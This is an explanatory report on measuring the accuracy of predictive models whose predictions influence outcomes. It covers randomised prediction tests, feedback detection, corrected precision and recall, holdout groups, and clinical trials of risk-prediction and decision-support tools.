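Neither an outside body nor a hospital's own staff can tell from ordinary records how much of a model's score the model itself caused. To find out, they usually have to change what people do, for instance by hiding the prediction in some cases or altering it at random. If that isn't allowed, they have to estimate how the predictions affected the outcomes.

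### Randomising the prediction

A bank might first test whether its predictions change outcomes at all. Comparing the default rates of flagged and unflagged borrowers won't show this, because any model with some skill flags riskier borrowers. Gower-Winter and Krempl use random assignment to remove that difference in risk.

1. For each case, the software ignores the case's features and issues a prediction of 0 or 1 with equal probability.
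2. People respond to the prediction as they normally would, and the team records the outcome.
3. A chi-squared test compares the outcome rates of the two groups.

Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same mix of cases, so a difference in outcomes must come from the predictions. A team can run the test before training a model, while it collects its first labels.

The number of cases depends on p₀ and p₁, the outcome rates after a prediction of 0 and of 1. For each group, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives

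N = χ² × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²],

where χ² is 3.841, the value that the test must exceed for significance at the 5% level. If 20% of borrowers default after a favourable prediction and 25% after an unfavourable one, N is 3.841 × 0.6975/0.005, or about 536.

A sample of 536 cases per group is too small for a reliable test, because it would miss a real five-point effect about half the time. The derivation sets the statistic for an average sample equal to the significance threshold of 3.841, and real samples fall above and below the average about equally often. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detection, which requires multiplying the formula's sample size by (1.96 + 0.84)²/1.96², or about 2.04.

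| Outcome rates | Cases per group, by the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 40 | 82 |
| 20% and 30% | 144 | 294 |
| 20% and 25% | 536 | 1,095 |
| 20% and 21% | 12,520 | 25,580 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a similar formula for predictions that change the outcome only when they would otherwise be wrong. Suppose half of all cases are heading for each outcome, and one in ten of the predictions that would have been wrong comes true because it was made. The outcome rates in the two groups then differ by ten points (55% and 45%), and the formula gives 192 cases per group, or about 392 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

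An effect too small to detect with the number of cases available lies in a "region of indistinguishability". With 100 cases per group and a 20% default rate after a favourable prediction, the region covers default rates from about 10% to 32% after an unfavourable prediction. With 10,000 cases per group, it shrinks to about 19% to 21%. The formula for the region places its edges where the test has only about an even chance of detecting the effect, so the ranges in which a team can't rely on the test are somewhat wider.

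Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too subtle to detect with an affordable or ethical number of cases, deploying a model in that setting without some other test may be inappropriate. That seems too strict for many uses, because an effect of one percentage point on the outcomes of flagged cases can't change precision by more than one point. The rule makes more sense where a one-point effect means many deaths.

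The test also averages over everyone, so if an unfavourable prediction makes some borrowers default and spurs others to repay, the two effects can cancel out. A significant difference shows that predictions influence outcomes, but finding no significant difference doesn't rule that influence out.

Gower-Winter and Krempl used logs from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Their test found an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 recommendations from the men's data. A position on a page isn't a forecast, so the result doesn't show how people respond to forecasts.

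Giving doctors random predictions that patients will die would be unethical, and people who knew the predictions were random would ignore them. Small random changes to numerical forecasts might work instead. A property website could add 2.5% to its estimates for randomly chosen homes and subtract 2.5% from the rest. If the first group sold for 0.75% more, reliance would be 0.75/5, or 0.15, close to Malik and Manzoor's figure for Zillow. The website could then remove the estimated noise from its recorded error and divide the rest by 0.85 to find the error without any influence. If sale prices typically vary by 10% around the value suggested by a home's features, the website would need about 2,800 homes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.75% difference.

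### A checkerboard for streams of cases

Predictions can also change which cases arrive next. A lender that approves one kind of applicant may attract more of them, even if each person's chance of repaying stays the same. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this effect.

1. The software divides the range of one feature, such as income, into bands. It predicts 1 for everyone in one band and 0 for everyone in the next, like the squares of a checkerboard.
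2. After a set number of cases, such as 1,000, the predictions swap.
3. For each period, the software compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. It measures how common the correctly predicted cases have become, and does the same for the wrongly predicted ones.
4. A statistical test compares the two sets of changes.

If the predictions influence who arrives, the mix of cases should shift after each swap. Outside causes rarely change on that schedule, so the test can distinguish their effects from the model's unless they change faster than the predictions do.

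In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the test nearly always detected strong feedback and rarely detected weak feedback. Gower-Winter and colleagues also tried DDM, a standard detector that monitors a model's error rate. DDM never detected the feedback, because it raises an alarm only when errors increase, and here the feedback could reduce them. A detector that monitors the inputs found the change when the model caused it, but could not identify the model as the cause.

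The checkerboard test gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback, although its significance threshold was 1%. It was nearly perfect on water-quality and loan data with added feedback, except when the feedback was of the weakest kind, but it failed on credit card data in which 0.17% of cases were positive. Detection also declined once the deployed model handled a quarter of the cases. That model soon pushed the data stream into a stable mix that left nothing to detect, so a team would have to run the test early. The team would also have to misclassify some real cases on purpose. All the evidence comes from simulated feedback.

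### Correcting precision and recall

A team that already knows its model affects outcomes will want to know what the score would have been otherwise. Ansari and colleagues derive an answer from the model's overall effect on the event rate, CE, which is the rate with the model minus the rate without it. They assume that the model affects only patients with an alert, so the whole effect falls on that group:

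corrected precision = observed precision − CE / P(alert).

Recall needs a similar adjustment:

corrected recall = 1 − P(event and no alert) / [P(event) − CE].

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and 100 alerts. The event occurs in 20 of the patients with an alert and 30 of those without one. Treatment prompted by the alerts prevents another 20 events, so CE is −0.02. Corrected precision is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, or 40%, and corrected recall is 1 − 0.03/0.07, or 57%.

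The formula also works when a model causes harm. At the cancer centre that withdrew radiotherapy, deaths rose from 40 to 50 per 100 patients, so CE is +0.10. The model classified half the patients as likely to die.

| | Hospital, observed | Hospital, corrected | Cancer centre, observed | Cancer centre, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Recall | 40% | 57% | 70% | 63% |

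Finding CE is the difficult part. A hospital could use the event rate from before it introduced the model, but only if nothing else has changed, which Ansari and colleagues call an untestable and often false assumption. If the old rate was 7% but the rate without the model would now be 6%, using the old rate gives a precision of 40% when the true precision is 30%. A one-percentage-point error in the event rate becomes a ten-point error in precision because only one patient in ten has an alert.

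Their preferred method calculates CE from the treatment:

CE = (effect of treatment on those treated now × share treated now) − (effect on those treated before × share treated before).

If treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, and doctors treated 10% of patients before the model and 20% afterwards, CE is −0.04 + 0.02, or −0.02. To calculate CE, the hospital needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which it might get from a trial or from careful analysis of its records. Ansari and colleagues argue that this effect often stays the same over time, so a hospital may need to estimate it only once.

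An estimate from records can be badly wrong if doctors use unrecorded signs to choose whom to treat. In the hospital where doctors mostly treated the sicker patients, a treatment that lowered risk by 20 points appeared to lower it by 2. Using that figure here would correct precision from 20% to 22% instead of 40%. If the estimated effect is wrong by the same amount before and after the hospital adopts the model, the error in precision is that amount multiplied by the number of extra treatments per alert. Ansari and colleagues note that this error almost disappears where capacity is fixed, as in an intensive care unit that is always full, because the model can't add any treatments. But the model may still change which patients get the beds, and then the error in the estimated effect might not stay the same.

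The equations were tested on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians in four scenarios, ranging from a new treatment introduced with the model to a second new tool promoting the same treatment. Corrected precision, recall and specificity stayed close to their true values in all four, although precision was unstable at high cutoffs, where there were few alerts. In every scenario, however, the simulated clinicians gave no weight to signs that only they could see, so the simulations support the algebra but don't test its most doubtful assumption.

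The equations also fail if the model affects patients without an alert. Suppose 10 of the hospital's 30 other events happened because staff paid less attention to patients the model had rated safe. Without the model, there would have been 60 events, 40 of them among the flagged patients, so the true precision is 40% and the true recall is 67%. The equations would instead give 30% and 50%. The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient. Unlike a CUSUM chart, which shows only that something has changed, it estimates the score itself.

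### Cases without the model's influence

Measuring forecasting skill directly requires cases that the model did not affect. They are easiest to collect before launch, in a silent test that stores predictions without showing them to anyone. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges*, the protocol for a trial in American primary care, describes a four-month silent test of a model that predicts opioid overdoses. A silent test withholds no existing care, but its results become less relevant as the patients and their care change.

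After launch, a team can keep a no-model group. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) calls this a holdout set. In the hospital whose treatment cut complications from 40% to 20%, patients in this group would still have a 40% complication rate if doctors didn't treat them. The hospital could use their outcomes to score the current model and train the next one, which would stop the forecasts from alternating. To measure the 40% rate to within about five points, it would need roughly 400 patients, and about 80 of them would have a complication that treatment would have prevented.

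With a larger no-model group, more of its members are harmed, but the next model is better for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues look for the size that minimises the total harm, and demonstrate their method on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. As an invented example, suppose a score guides the care of 100,000 people, each person in the no-model group has an extra 2% risk of a complication, and the next model's imprecision causes 50,000/n complications, where n is the size of the group. The total is lowest, at around 63 complications, when the group has about 1,600 people. With a group of 500 or 5,000, the total is 110.

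The software can calculate predictions for the no-model group as long as nobody sees them. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, did this at two Swedish ambulance centres. When several low-priority patients were waiting for one free ambulance, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher which patient a model rated most at risk or stored the risk scores without showing them.

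The model could still affect the hidden group in two ways. Dispatchers might repeat the comparison until they saw a score, so the software gave the same patients the same assignment each time. Dispatchers might also learn from the model and make better decisions without it, so the researchers planned to check whether decisions in the hidden group improved over time.

Spangler and colleagues also measured the outcome independently. Their model had learned from what happened to earlier patients, including whether the ambulance crew used lights and sirens on the way to hospital. A prediction could influence such decisions. In the trial, they instead judged which patient was sickest from the first vital signs that crews recorded, and the crews didn't know which patients were in which group.

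Independent measurement is most useful when the recorded label may have been copied from the prediction. In the sepsis example, where clinicians recorded every alert as correct, doctors who hadn't seen the alerts could re-examine a random 100 of the flagged patients and would find that about half didn't have sepsis. This check takes specialists' time but doesn't withhold anything from the patients. Independent appraisals of house prices are less reliable, because the earlier sales that appraisers use for comparison may already reflect online estimates.

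The equivalent test for selective labels is a random audit of the cases that nobody examined. The bank that missed 40 frauds among 9,900 unflagged payments could check 1,000 of them at random and would expect to find about four frauds. It would then estimate that it had missed about 40, but with so few frauds in the sample, the plausible range would run from about 11 to 101. The model's true recall could therefore be anywhere from 37% to 85%. This rules out the recorded 100%, but the range is still wide even though the audit takes ten times as many checks as the bank makes on its alerts. The bank would find more frauds with the same number of checks if it sampled payments scored just below the cutoff more heavily and gave each of them a smaller weight in the estimate.

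### Withholding a model that may help

Ansari and colleagues object to having a group of patients treated without the model because clinicians may come to depend on a model so much that it becomes part of normal care. Hiding its output could then endanger patients or unfairly reduce the care they get.

NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial in 74 hospital units of an early-warning system that uses nurses' records. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. If the effect were the same elsewhere, a hospital with 60,000 admissions a year that kept 5% of them in a no-model group would have about 12 more deaths a year than if it used the system for everyone. The group would have only about 28 deaths in total, too few to measure the model's accuracy well, and it would be hard to justify keeping such a group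 permanently.

Most models don't have evidence like this, and the American figures on authorised devices suggest that very few have been tested for their effect on patients' health. Until someone tests a model, patients without it may be safer, as they would have been at the cancer centre. Updating a model on distorted records also harms patients, as in the hospital where the second version doubled the number of complications. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that a holdout set is a safe and practical way to update a model, although they describe a trade-off in which patients in the set may give up some benefit for the sake of later patients.

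A hospital can sometimes estimate a model's effect without withholding alerts from anyone who would normally receive them. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers compare patients just above the alert cutoff with patients just below it, who are nearly identical except for the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to 9,938 patients at one hospital. The alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of an emergency team call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. Staff decide on the first two, so the alert might change how often staff call for help as well as how sick patients become. The method also gives little information about patients far from the cutoff, including those at highest risk.

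### Trials of the effect on people

A cluster-randomised trial can show whether using a model leaves people better off, which neither a corrected score nor a no-model score can. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Randomising individual patients is simpler, but a doctor who sees predictions for half of them may treat the rest differently.

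Grouping patients by doctor means a trial needs more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If each doctor has 100 patients and 1% of the variation in outcomes is between doctors, the trial needs about twice as many patients (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 25%, it would need about 2,200 patients (22 doctors) per group instead of 1,095 patients.

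A comparison of outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper but can mislead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies may change at the same time and that outcomes may already be rising or falling. After the cancer centre adopted the model, survival there fell by ten points. A new drug that raised everyone's survival by ten points in the same year would have hidden the harm.

Launching a model at different sites on different dates helps separate its effect from a national trend, which should also affect sites that haven't started yet. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* analysed 164,761 admissions at three South Korean hospitals with staggered start dates, and found 21% fewer cardiac arrests on general wards after launch. With only three hospitals and no randomisation, a local change at one of them could still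 account for part of the result.

Comparing patients by how staff responded to an alert is riskier. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* counted patients as guided if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours of an alert, and counted everyone else with an alert as usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the 1,409 guided patients and 2.07% of the other 1,497, or about 15 and 31 patients. A patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert, before anyone has responded, would fall into the usual-care group. If the study included such patients, 16 of them would explain the whole difference, even if reassessment did nothing. The researchers adjusted for other differences between patients, but that wouldn't correct for this problem.

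A stepped-wedge trial keeps the staggered launch but randomises the order in which sites get the model, and every site eventually gets it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a protocol for one such trial. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a company in Seoul.

Spangler and colleagues' ambulance trial measured whether dispatchers made better decisions, an outcome between accuracy and benefit. Dispatchers sent the first free ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time when they saw the model's advice and 62.5% when they didn't. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers stopped after 1,245 of their planned 1,500 comparisons. Even 1,500 seems low. They expected an improvement from 65.3% to 70.3%. By a standard calculation, they needed about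 1,370 comparisons in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,500 in total, the chance would be about 55%.

### Accurate predictions without better outcomes

The clearest case of accuracy without benefit comes from a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) of a model that predicts blood clots in hospitalised children. Of the 135 children who developed clots, the model had flagged 121 in advance, according to The Hospitalist, and it flagged about 10% of the children who didn't. Yet clots were no less common in the group whose doctors used the predictions. VUMC's *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023) says providers were reluctant to follow the recommendation to start blood thinners.

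Because the clot rate hardly changed, the recorded recall of 90% is probably close to the model's real forecasting skill. If doctors had treated every flagged child and prevented half of those clots, about 75 children instead of 135 would have had clots, and recorded recall would have been about 81%.

A smaller trial tested whether predictions of kidney transplant failure would prompt doctors and patients to discuss what to do next. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, 14 of 36 patients whose doctors had access to the predictions reported such a conversation, compared with 16 of 40 in usual care. Feedback from users suggested that few of them used the tool much.

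The most recent example is a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics of a large language model tool that checked clinicians' notes and flagged possible mistakes. The tool gave advice instead of forecasting an outcome, so its accuracy is how often that advice was good. Epocrates reports that experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, but that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in usual care. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved clinical decisions without significantly changing patients' short-term outcomes.

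Michigan Public (2026) describes the same result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, so the 23% probably comes from an analysis that adjusted for differences between the groups. The trial had 9,691 patients, too few to show whether the tool helped. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for the trial's sponsor, the health nonprofit PATH, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care". A large enough trial would need about 139,000 people.
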